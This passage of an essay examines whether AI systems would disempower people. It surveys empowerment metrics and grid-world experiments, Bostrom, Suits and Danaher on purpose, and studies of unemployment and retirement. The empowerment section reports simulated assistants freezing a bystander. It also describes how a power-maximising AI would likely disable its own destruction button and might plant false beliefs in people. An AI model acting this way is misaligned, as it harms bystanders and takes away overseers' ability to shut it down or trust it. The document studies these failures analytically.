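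A single superintelligence aligned with people's reflective wants could protect human institutions, but it would then be a kind master over people. The risk looks different with many AI systems, each aligned with its own user. Ordinary voters could lose their influence even if every firm's system did exactly what the firm wanted.

One reply is that most individuals already have very little control over society. A typical person's vote almost never decides an election, and their purchases don't move prices. Nobody asked them whether they wanted smartphones, or whether their job should move abroad. Yet most people in this position are reasonably happy and find meaning in families and hobbies that don't affect history. If distant bankers and officials already make the decisions that affect people most, it may matter little to people when machines replace those decision-makers, especially if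 people also become much richer. Aristocratic families lost most of their political power, and their descendants still live more comfortably than their ancestors did. One reader of Mitelut and colleagues' summary similarly suggested that cities, mass media, religion and electoral democracy may already deplete people's agency.

The reply is probably right that an ordinary day would change little. But the happiness of people without power is evidence about whether people need control, and the premise is that they would have control. The reply also leaves out how much each person gains from shared control. A million voters can dismiss a government even though each vote changes almost nothing, and the government treats people better because they can. Even people who never vote benefit from this, and they would lose that benefit if nobody's vote mattered.

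### Measuring a person's power

Some researchers want to build AI systems that protect human power directly, without having to work out what people want. For that they need a way to measure power. A common choice is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 and defined as the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the largest amount of information that a line can carry. In this case the person's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. In symbols,

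E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state S′, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the person's action A is known. The difference, I(A; S′), is the information the action gives about the later state. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) the person could use to choose an action.

A person is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If they are equally likely to use any door, the uncertainty about where they will end up is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing which door they used removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 2 bits. Doubling the number of doors and rooms adds 1 bit. If each of the four doors leads to its proper room only three times in four, and otherwise to one of the other three at random, empowerment drops to about 0.8 bits. If every door leads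 to a random room, empowerment is zero, even though the person may still end up in any of the four. Similarly, someone whose superintelligent helper arranges everything could have many possible futures and no influence over which of them happens.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on how people actually behave rather than on the maximum influence they could have. If the four actions open to Mitelut and colleagues' simulated person lead to four different states, that person has 2 bits of empowerment both before and after the AI's influence. Effective empowerment falls to zero once the person always chooses the same action, because the action then gives no information. So whether the AI has reduced the person's agency depends on whether unused options count. They seem to, since a man who has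 never thought of leaving his wife still has more agency than one whom the law forbids to leave.

An AI that increases one person's power may also reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each grid had a user, a bystander and an AI assistant, and both people kept trying to reach target squares. The assistant learned either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

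| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither kind of training gave the assistant any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think this was rarer under the empowerment objective because its calculation already assumed a bystander who moved at random. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect a modelling choice. The percentages also count small and large losses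 equally, and a tiny grid is far simpler than a society.

Yang and colleagues also tested rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of both people, using 106 layouts where the earlier objective had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. They gave the two people equal weight, and acknowledge that their method doesn't determine what the weights should be.

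Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way to choose the weights. They measure power by how many goals a person could reach, regardless of which goals the person actually has. Someone who can bring about any one of k results with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with the doors. Unreliable options count for less, because the calculation squares the probability of reaching each goal before adding up the results. Suppose someone must choose between two coin tosses, with a different prize for each of the four possible results. They can reach each prize with probability one half, which squares to one quarter. The four quarters add up to one, and log₂ 1 is zero, so this choice is worth zero bits, while a choice between two certain prizes is worth one bit.

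They also trained a simulated robot to increase this kind of power for a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test used one simulated person on a small grid, so it shows only that the method can work.

Heitzig and Potham discourage the AI from concentrating power in a few people by giving each person a penalty, which in the simplest case is 1 divided by the number of goals that person can reach. If two people can each reach two goals, the total penalty is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI leaves one of them with only one reachable goal, that person's penalty alone rises to 1. The total then stays above 1 however many goals the other person gains, so the AI never has a reason to make that trade.

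With three people, the AI can have a reason to take away one person's last choice. If each person starts with two options, the total is 1.5. If one person loses their last choice while the other two get five options each, it falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the strength of the protection adjustable by raising the number of goals to a power ξ before dividing. One person's last choice is then safe against any gain to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each. Protecting it against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the AI would almost ignore everyone except the people with the least power.

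The two papers also work out how such an AI would tend to behave, and much of this looks good for human agency. The AI would ask for confirmation before acting on a command that might be a mistake, and it would bind itself to respond to commands in predictable ways so that people could plan. In other respects it would resemble the kind master. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would leave people able to achieve less. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when human power, as the papers measure it, increases. On Pettit's view they clearly are, because people would have many options but no way to dismiss the system that supplied them.

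Both of their papers measure human power by adding up what each person could achieve separately, and in the later one Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate people's power over one another, which leaves out much of politics. If a thousand townspeople elect one of two mayors, each voter has almost no power by this measure, because the other votes nearly always settle the result. Together, the townspeople have one bit of power, because they can choose between two outcomes. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could also count the power of groups. Without something like this, an AI built to protect human power would have little reason to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could take away the town's one bit while hardly changing any single voter's measured power.

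## Whether purpose depends on being needed

Someone could have great power over her own life and still see little point in using it. The second premise of the case for augmentation is that people need to be of use, and that comfort or pleasure does not make up for not being needed. This might be a psychological claim, that people who are of no use become unhappy, or a claim about what makes a life good, which could be true even of people who felt content.

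In the future that Bostrom imagines in *Deep Utopia*, human nature has become fully malleable, so anyone who was unhappy about being useless could ask the superintelligence to remove the unhappiness. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, points out that people could feel as much meaning as they liked, and that the remaining worry is whether the feeling would be mistaken. Bostrom takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. As Chace relates it, Peer's life is boring even though he never feels bored.

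### Why hobbies lose their point

According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a "relatively superficial" problem, which a society could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to live with because it affects hobbies too.

Many hobbies that people think they value for their own sake are partly means to something else, as Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains in its account of Bostrom's argument. A man who runs probably says he likes running, but he also wants a healthy heart, and on a wet morning that may be why he goes. If a device kept him fit while he slept, he would find out how much he likes running itself. A woman studying Portuguese would be in a similar position if she could have the language installed by the evening. Chace adds shopping, gardening and collecting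 antiques as further examples.

In his interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. A shortcut to the goal makes the effort unnecessary, and anyone who knows about the shortcut can no longer give the goal as a reason for making the effort.

This argument applies only to reasons that depend on an activity's result. A gardener who no longer needs to dig to get tomatoes may still want a morning outdoors with her hands in the soil, and that gives her a reason to dig. Some activities have no shortcut. Brain editing could give someone the memory of a concert, but a person who wanted to listen to the music would still have to listen to it.

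### Pleasure, experience and activity for its own sake

Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, richness of experience, activity that people value for itself, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their culture. Raising a child is a hard test for all five because the outcome matters so much. Suppose a father is teaching his six-year-old daughter to read. A robot nanny, Bostrom's perfect parent substitute, would teach her faster and with fewer tears, and do everything else better too. The father therefore does his daughter some harm by teaching her himself.

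Bostrom thinks that people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it might be the most important thing in such a future. But the father can have all the pleasure he wants without teaching his daughter, so pleasure gives him no reason to teach her. Richness of experience means taking pleasure in something, such as beauty, truth or goodness. The father could watch with more attention and delight than any tired parent can manage now as his daughter grows up, but he would only be watching. Alexander defends this sort of life by comparing it to that of scholars who spend their careers appreciating great books, which nobody thinks is meaningless. However, scholars also teach and publish, and presumably hope that somebody will learn from their work.

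The father may also value teaching for itself. A bad guitarist who loves playing alone in his room harms nobody, but the father's teaching puts his daughter through months of struggle that the nanny would have spared her. How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. Parents today move house for a better job or have another child, knowing that this may not be ideal for the children they already have, and few people blame them. If the nanny is only slightly better, the time together could easily be worth more than the difference. If the nanny would make the girl much healthier and happier, a loving father would probably let it take over.

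### Artificial purpose and the definition of a game

An artificial purpose is a goal that people set themselves for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and anyone who did could carry it there, so the golfer's goal has to include the rule that only a club may move the ball.

The philosopher Bernard Suits had worked out this structure in *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue about games and utopia. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, and golf has all of them:

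- There is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The player uses only the means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
- The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

On this definition, better technology cannot make games pointless, because a game already requires players to turn down an easier method. Climbers can already reach high places by helicopter but prefer to walk. Technology could even create games. If anyone can have a perfect loaf by asking for it, a person who kneads dough by hand for the sake of baking is playing a game. Suits concluded that playing games would be the main occupation in utopia. Antunes observes in *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism* that Suits's definition has been influential, but that there is a gap in the literature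 on how it applies to utopia.

Bostrom considers the complaint that such purposes are fake, and Suits's work partly answers it. Suits distinguishes the goal of a game from a player's reason for playing, which he says is not strictly part of the game. A golfer needs to believe that an afternoon of golf is worth having, perhaps because she enjoys getting better at it or likes the people she plays with, but she doesn't need to believe that it matters where the ball is. Her reasons are real even though the goal is arbitrary. But the rules of golf don't provide those reasons, so an unlimited supply of games won't help someone who sees no reason to do anything.

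Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Suppose a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete over who followed the perfect programme most closely, and one might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies instead, the richest would buy the best one and win. These problems would affect some sports more than others. People still play chess against much stronger opponents, even though the usual rating formula predicts that a player rated 400 points higher will score about 91 percent. Players could also agree not to consult the computer, just as sports already forbid other efficient methods.

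Artificial purpose does not help the father, however. To treat raising his daughter as a game, he would have to turn down the nanny just to make the activity possible. That is fine in golf, but wrong in raising a child or in any other activity where someone else has to live with the result.

### Purposes that come from other people

The fifth defence rests on the fact that people want particular things from particular people. In Bostrom's simplest case, A cares whether B gets what she wants, and B wants A to do something himself. A then has a purpose that he did not make up, and no machine can fulfil it for him. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gave the example of a wedding speech. A couple who asked a friend to speak might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written every word, even if the speech was very good.

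This is the best of the five defences for the father. If his daughter wants him to read to her at bedtime, it doesn't matter that the nanny reads better. Meeting that wish makes her life go better, so he is useful in the ordinary sense when he reads to her. The defence therefore suggests that people would still be useful to those who want them in particular, but it doesn't show that people can do without being useful. A firm believer in the second premise could accept it and conclude that most people don't need augmentation.

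But people might stop wanting each other's company. A girl who has had a perfect AI nanny since birth may ask for the nanny at bedtime instead of her parents. Greenberg has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, and he worries that next year she won't. Bostrom expects some AI companions to become very compelling. He is unsure whether this would be bad, since a generation that grew up with them might regard the preference for human company as a hang-up of older people.

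People could also create such wants deliberately. Bostrom suggests that someone could give a friend a purpose by arranging to be happier if the friend does a certain thing. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber is like a firefighter who puts out a fire that a colleague lit to keep him busy. The help is real, but everyone would have been better off if the fire had never been lit. By contrast, the small-town doctor who sits with her dying neighbour is responding to loneliness that no one created to give her a purpose.

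Traditions avoid the problem in much the same way, since most of them existed before anyone wanted a purpose from them. Bostrom argues that robots performing a ritual would not be continuing the tradition. Alexander writes that no machine can fast for someone else on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can honour that wish. He worries that a superintelligence might settle which religion is true. If none is, believers lose their reason for the ritual, and if one is, going to church might become like filing taxes. In either case, the descendants would still have their reason to remember their grandmother.

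Bostrom adds that there may be many "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's days a beautiful shape, that people barely notice now because more urgent concerns obscure them. He thinks it would be odd to devote a life to these values while there is hunger and injustice to deal with, and that it would make sense to care about them more once those problems are gone. This may be right, but people who care more about them because nothing more important is left may still have lost something.

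### Hammerton's objections

Hammerton finds two reasons for optimism in the book. One is that lives in a deep utopia could be rich enough in pleasure, beauty and challenge to make up for a lack of meaning. The other is that meaning may not require usefulness. In reply to Metz, who holds that meaning requires people to produce value, Bostrom argues that a virtuous person could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than anyone has today. Under his own theory of meaning, "encompassing transcendental purpose", such love and appreciation can be enough for a meaningful life.

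In response to the first reason, Hammerton argues that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh different kinds of value against each other, and that without such an explanation nobody can tell whether the pleasures are worth the loss. In response to the second, he argues that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory against its rivals, so the book shows only that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia. Hammerton acknowledges that Bostrom may not have been trying to settle such questions.

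The second premise, that comfort and pleasure do not make up for being useless, is also a claim about weights, and it needs a defence as much as Bostrom's does. Usefulness cannot outweigh everything, since hardly anyone would bring back smallpox to give doctors something to treat. A supporter of the premise could reply that health matters more than usefulness and comfort matters less, but would then have to explain why.

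Bostrom's alternative to Metz also has a difficulty. On Bostrom's theory, the father could have a meaningful life by loving his daughter while the nanny did everything for her. But love normally includes doing things for the person, or at least being ready to. The father could still be ready, like a lifeguard at a pool where nobody ever gets into trouble. After forty years, some lifeguards would think they had spent their time well, and others would wish they had done different work.

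### Danaher on becoming obsolete

Danaher reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's by asking what it means for a person to become obsolete. He distinguishes three causes. A person's abilities can decline through age, illness or accident. The standards around the person can change, as they do for a Catholic priest in a country that is becoming less religious. Or rivals can improve, as happened to human computers and would happen to everyone alongside a superintelligence. How badly people suffer depends on how fast the change comes, whether they can retrain, and whether society can find other outlets for their abilities.

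He also distinguishes four forms of obsolescence, depending on whether it is real or only perceived and whether it covers a few activities or nearly all of them.

| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Has happened, for example to the human computers | Has happened where people stopped developing a skill that still had some use |
| General | Uncertain; someone in a persistent vegetative state may be an example | Plausible; people often wrongly assume that the old have nothing to contribute |

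Danaher doubts that technology could make people obsolete in general. He argues that human purposes have no obvious limit, because people keep finding new things to do. He adds that people value some activities, such as chess, for the performance rather than the result, so being worse than a machine gives them no reason to stop. He thinks friendship and family life are probably similar.

The argument from unlimited purposes is weak against a superintelligence, because people could keep inventing useful tasks forever and find that the machine was better at each one. The argument from games is stronger, but it shows that people can have reasons to act even where they are not useful, not that they will always be useful somewhere. That is enough to cast doubt on the second premise, which would be false if this kind of purpose were all anyone needed.

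Chess is also a favourable example. Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, lost four of five games to a DeepMind program in 2016. He later retired, explaining that he could no longer enjoy the game. His case doesn't refute Danaher, since other people still play Go, but it suggests that some players value being the best there is as well as playing.

Danaher considers general obsolescence uncertain but does not rule it out. Societies built around work might fail to create new occupations in time, which would leave people obsolete in practice. People can also fall behind one another in activities they value for their own sake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is concerned with this danger in his writing on enhancement.

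### Reasons to welcome obsolescence

Danaher goes further and gives two reasons to welcome a world in which people are widely obsolete. The first is that obsolescence would free them from other people's standards. His extreme example is a fit young man in Nazi Germany, who would have faced great pressure to fight, while an older or weaker man might have been left alone. He also quotes the eighteenth-century writer Madame de Lambert, who thought old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". Most people today have to make themselves employable whether or not they like what that involves. Danaher thinks people would be freer if nobody imposed standards on them, even good ones.

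His other reason is that a culture which did not measure people by their contribution would let them enjoy what machines produce without feeling humiliated by it. He argues that if machines will surpass people anyway, it is better to build such a culture than to resist in vain. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher favours a "Virtual Utopia", in which people stop trying to stay relevant to how the world is run and live largely in virtual worlds that technology sustains.

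Danaher tests this against the case of Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and trains for twenty years, but is surpassed by a robot just as he finishes. Danaher accepts that this is bad for Albert. But Albert chose from the careers his society offered, in a culture that had taught him a successful career was the main route to happiness. Children who grew up with other ideals would not be disappointed in the same way.

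This reply may be right about ambition, but it is less convincing about the wish to help patients. If Albert wants to be a surgeon because he once watched his brother bleed to death, his reason is that people were dying and he could learn to save them, not merely that society handed him a standard. The reply also helps only later generations, and relying on it is risky because a culture could make people content with almost any loss by raising them not to want what they had lost. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that the loss was small.

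Danaher uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of virtue to answer the charge that an obsolete life would be hollow. MacIntyre holds that people develop virtues within particular practices, each with its own goods. A chess player can learn courage and grace in defeat, and a team can learn to cooperate, without producing anything that others need. But MacIntyre also requires that a practice fit a person's life story and the moral tradition of the community. Danaher concedes that someone who believes only an economic contribution gives life value is unlikely to live well this way. His answer therefore relies on the culture changing first, or at least quickly enough for people like Albert.

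### The case against invented goals

Someone who wants to be needed can accept everything Danaher says about chess, because players' enjoyment of it is weak evidence about a life without serious responsibilities. Chess players today also have jobs, children, elderly parents and a vote, and a game may be satisfying partly because it is a break from such responsibilities.

Such a life would lack stakes. A surgeon's mistake can kill a patient, whereas a chess player who blunders can start another game. Alexander is attracted to a passing suggestion in Bostrom's book that there could be zones without rescue, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. He asks whether the climber may change her mind after falling, and whether the law should allow a zone in which she can't. But even if those questions have answers, the zone would make failure matter without making success matter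 to anyone else.

People would also know that they had invented their goals. Suits took this problem seriously. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, his hero has a vision of people in utopia who realise that their carpentry and science are only games and conclude that such lives are hardly worth living. They then persuade themselves that handmade houses are better, come to see the computers as enemies, and ban them. Eventually everyone believes that the work is necessary again.

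Alexander mentions a gentler way to forget, in which a person lives in a simulation as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of utopia. The simulated Napoleon would wrongly believe that his decisions had real stakes, much like the doctor whose clinic overrules her diagnoses without telling her. But if he had chosen the simulation in advance, he would at least have deceived only himself.

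The strongest objection is that a game cannot satisfy the wish to help others. A woman who wants to relieve suffering doesn't want to pretend to relieve it, and she would be appalled if someone were made to suffer so that she could help. Bostrom's bedtime reader and the neighbour's visitor could still help, but only with what people want from them personally. Nobody could feed the hungry, cure a stranger or discover something that everyone would be glad to know.

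One could reply, without appealing to games, that if she wants people to stop suffering, the superintelligence has given her exactly that. Her only unfulfilled wish is to be the one who relieves the suffering, which is less admirable. We would think badly of a doctor who was sorry to hear of a cure because she had hoped to find it herself. But a doctor could be glad of the cure and still have lost something. Parents can likewise be proud when their children leave home and then find the house too quiet, and their loss is real even if they wouldn't want the children to be dependent on them again.

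### Whether value lies in the outcome or in the doing

Bostrom and Danaher seem to place value in the doing. Supporters of the second premise, who want to be needed, must also hold that it matters who does the good. If only outcomes mattered, a superintelligence that cured every patient would be pure gain, even though no human had cured anyone, and the premise would be false. But they must also hold that the doing counts only if it makes a difference. On this view, a surgeon does not get what she needs from operating on a patient whom a machine would otherwise have cured just as well.

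Bostrom and Danaher have to assume that doing something well can be worthwhile even when it makes no difference to the result. This is easy to believe about singing in the shower but harder to believe about a whole life. They can accept that people lose something when they are no longer needed, as long as enough remains to make life worthwhile.

The condition that what a person does must make a difference may be too strict. Many people today do work that someone else would have done equally well. If a hospital appoints one of two equally good surgeons, she may save hundreds of lives that the other would have saved. Few people would say that this makes her career pointless. If they are right not to, the second premise cannot require each person to be irreplaceable.

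Supporters of the view that purpose depends on being needed can answer that somebody had to do the surgeon's operations, and that patients could not do without her profession. Restrepo's claim that today's workers would be missed is likewise true of them as a group. On this version of the view, people need to belong to a group that others depend on, and a superintelligence would leave no such profession. But a surgeon is not usually thinking during an operation about what would happen if her whole profession vanished. If she finds her work worthwhile because she is doing something difficult and good for her patient, most of that would remain even if a machine could operate instead, provided the patient was willing to have her do it.

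The wish to be needed may also be specific to certain cultures. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer considers this a stronger reply than the ones Bostrom spends most of his time on. A commenter there found it implausible that people would stay sad about having no discoveries left to make when they could engineer the sadness away. If the need is only psychological, removing it would be simpler than augmenting everyone until they were useful again. But some people would refuse, as a widow might refuse a pill that ended her grief, because they believed they were right to mind not being needed.

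## What is known about people who are no longer needed

If people need to be of use, those who have lost their usefulness should be worse off in ways that money does not fix. No society has existed in which nobody was needed, so the evidence comes from people who lost a job, retired, received money without working for it, or saw a machine surpass them at what they did best. Most of them lost more than their usefulness. A man whose factory closes loses his usefulness, his wages and his standing in the town, and any of these losses could explain why he stops getting up in the morning.

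### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed in the Great Depression and left most residents without work. In the winter of 1931–32, a team that included Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel gathered information on every inhabitant and asked people to record how they spent their days. One unemployed man wrote on his time sheet that in the meantime it got to be noon. The team's book, *Marienthal* (1933), became a classic of social research.

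Although the villagers had more free time than ever, they did less with it. Oeser, who summarised the study in 1939, reports that people were late even for meals and that 88 of 100 men carried no watch. The village library was free and well stocked, but McMurry found that it lent 49 percent fewer books in 1931 than in 1929, and that each reader borrowed fewer. The team classed 23 percent of families as unbroken, 69 percent as resigned and 8 percent as broken, meaning they had stopped looking after their children or keeping up appearances. But according to Beaumont, people also settled old feuds, and they planted flowers on at least a sixth of each garden plot while neighbours were stealing cats and dogs to eat.

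The study had no comparison group, and poverty could account for much of what the team saw. For example, parents stopped their children from playing roughly because they could not replace torn clothes. The labels "resigned" and "broken" were the team's own judgements. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that the book's admirers have largely overlooked its political origins. Marienthal's advantage over most studies of unemployment is that nearly the whole village lost its role together. But the villagers knew that people elsewhere were working, and at first they passed on rumours that the mill would reopen. People under an aligned superintelligence would not be poor or waiting for their jobs to come back.

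Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, regular activity, contact with other people, a share in some common purpose, and a recognised place in society. Only the common purpose is about being useful, and she described it as people taking part in "collective enterprises where they can feel useful". An amateur choir can supply the other four through regular rehearsals, music to practise, the company of people its members would not otherwise meet, and solos for the best singers.

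*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that free time alone would lead people to such activities. It reports that more than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2 percent centre their lives on it. It also reports that the share who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61 percent in 1992 to 48.5 percent in 2022. The author, who runs an institute that teaches through Socratic dialogue, wants institutions such as choirs, sports leagues and volunteer fire departments to prepare young people for serious leisure. Many of the people in these figures have jobs, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would do with forty more free hours a week. The Marienthal library is better evidence for the essay's view, though hungry and worried people may read less whether or not they have work.

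### A guaranteed job in the same town

Ninety years later, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every resident of Marienthal's municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme as an experiment and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They matched 62 people in pairs by age, sex, education, health, past benefits and time out of work, and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down. Most joined a new social enterprise in jobs such as carpentry, tailoring and gardening, at the minimum wage for the occupation. One 60-year-old man, who had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years, catalogued the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

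In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, 21 people from that group and 22 from the other answered questions based on Jahoda's list. The table gives the difference between the groups' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability of a gain at least that large if the jobs had no effect.

| What the questions measured | Gain in the early group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
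| Freedom from financial strain | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Activity | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Common purpose | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Structure of time | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The average of the six rose by 0.11, and a separate measure of well-being rose by 0.15. Anxiety and depression improved by about 0.05 each, which could easily be chance. These figures understate the effect of working, because some people in the early group had not yet found a job. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effect of employment itself would be about twice as large.

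The early group also had €392 a month more to live on, €1,280 instead of €888. Kasy and Lehner think this is unlikely to explain such large effects. Money clearly explains part of them, since financial strain accounts for almost a third of the rise in the average. The average of the other five measures still rose by 0.09.

The results give less support to the claim that people need to be useful. The survey's closest measure of usefulness was its set of questions on common purpose, which asked whether people felt they made a meaningful contribution to society and were a valuable part of it. Scores on these questions showed one of the smallest gains. The trial had 43 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so this does not show that usefulness is unimportant. However, the evidence for money and recognition is stronger.

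Some of the gain in status seems to have come from the promise of a job, before anyone in the later group had started work. Members of that group scored 0.61 on the status index, compared with 0.50 among similar unemployed people in nearby towns. The index includes a question about whether people expect their status to improve, so the difference may partly reflect hope. Fewer than 35 percent of those approached in the other towns responded, and those who did may not have been typical.

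A year later, with both groups at work, participants scored 0.13 higher on the average of the six measures than unemployed people in those towns. The benefits lasted even though the government had created many of the jobs for the workers' sake. A government with a superintelligence could do the same, but the jobs in Marienthal also served other people. Gardeners grew vegetables that anyone could pick for free, and other participants helped elderly neighbours through the day. The trial did not test whether people would benefit as much from work that a machine could do better.

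### What money does not explain

Other studies more cleanly separate the effect of losing income from the effect of losing work. In 1998 the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann published an analysis of a survey that tracked the life satisfaction of working-age men in Germany from year to year. They compared each man with himself at other times, which ruled out the explanation that gloomy men were more likely to lose their jobs. Unemployment greatly reduced satisfaction, and the lost income explained much less of the fall than everything else about being unemployed.

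An experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, published in 2022, gives better evidence still because it held pay constant. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into a group that received paid work, a group that received the same amount of money without working, and a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. When the paid work ended, 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay. The camps also resemble a society without work more than Austria does, because refugees there have few legal ways to earn a living, so someone without work is surrounded by others in the same position. But the refugees are also poor, confined and recently displaced by violence, so a few hours of almost any organised activity might do them good.

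Guaranteed-income experiments give people money without taking away their jobs, so they are better evidence of the effects of money than of the effects of no longer being needed. In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, and they kept the money if they found work. In a survey at the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in a control group, though fewer than a third of either group responded. In a larger American experiment, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Recipients' stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. They worked only an hour or two less a week.

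Kasy and Lehner also cite a review of cash transfers in poor and middle-income countries, which found small improvements in well-being and mental health, and an American study of unconditional payments, which found no benefit on any of its planned measures, including psychological well-being. Most recipients were still short of money after the payments, whereas people in the future considered here would have as much as they wanted, so these results don't show that money matters little. The experiments do suggest that people given a modest income mostly keep working. They may like to be useful, but they may also need the wages, since $1,000 a month is not enough to live on in most of the United States.

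### Status, retirement and usefulness

Unemployed people often feel ashamed when others around them have jobs, and this shame may have nothing to do with whether they are useful. The economist Andrew Clark found in a 2003 analysis of British data that unemployed people were less unhappy when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. If this pattern extended to a society where everyone was unemployed, being unemployed there would carry no shame.

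When someone who has been unemployed for years reaches pension age, his daily life stays the same and he is no more useful than before, but people no longer expect him to have a job. In a 2014 study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow people into retirement. The life satisfaction of the long-term unemployed rose substantially when they retired, while that of people who retired from a job hardly changed. Much of the harm that unemployment did to the first group seems to have come from failing to do what others expected of them.

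The second group, people who retire from a job, is at least as important because they lose a useful role. Their satisfaction does not fall on average, which suggests that being needed at work is not essential to it. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) studied sense of purpose directly, using data on 8,113 American adults between 2006 and 2018. They used the ages at which people qualify for a public pension to separate the effect of retirement from its causes. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

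Retirees have advantages that people made redundant by a superintelligence would lack. They can look back on decades of work, and younger people regard their leisure as earned. Many also become more useful at home, looking after grandchildren or a sick spouse. Someone who had never been needed would have no career to look back on, and a superintelligence could look after the grandchildren too. So retirement is good evidence that people can cope without a job, but weaker evidence that they can cope with never having been useful.

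How people feel during the day can also differ from how they judge their lives. In 2010 Knabe and three colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder than employed people during similar activities. But they spent the working day on things they enjoyed more than a job, so over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good. This can be read as support for the view that pleasant days do not make up for having no role. It could also mean that the unemployed were judging themselves by a standard they had learned from people with jobs, which Danaher thinks a different culture could change.

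Hardly any study changes usefulness while holding money, company and status fixed. A small experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) comes close. They paid 40 male students to assemble Lego figures, with less pay for each successive figure. In one group, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. In the other, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next. The pay was identical, but the first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. Nobody needed the figures in either case, so the students seem to have been discouraged by watching their work being undone. This suggests that a person's work should at least leave something behind, as a garden or a handmade table would even if a machine could have made a better one. But such a short experiment cannot show that futility makes a life go badly.

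### Chess and Go after the machines

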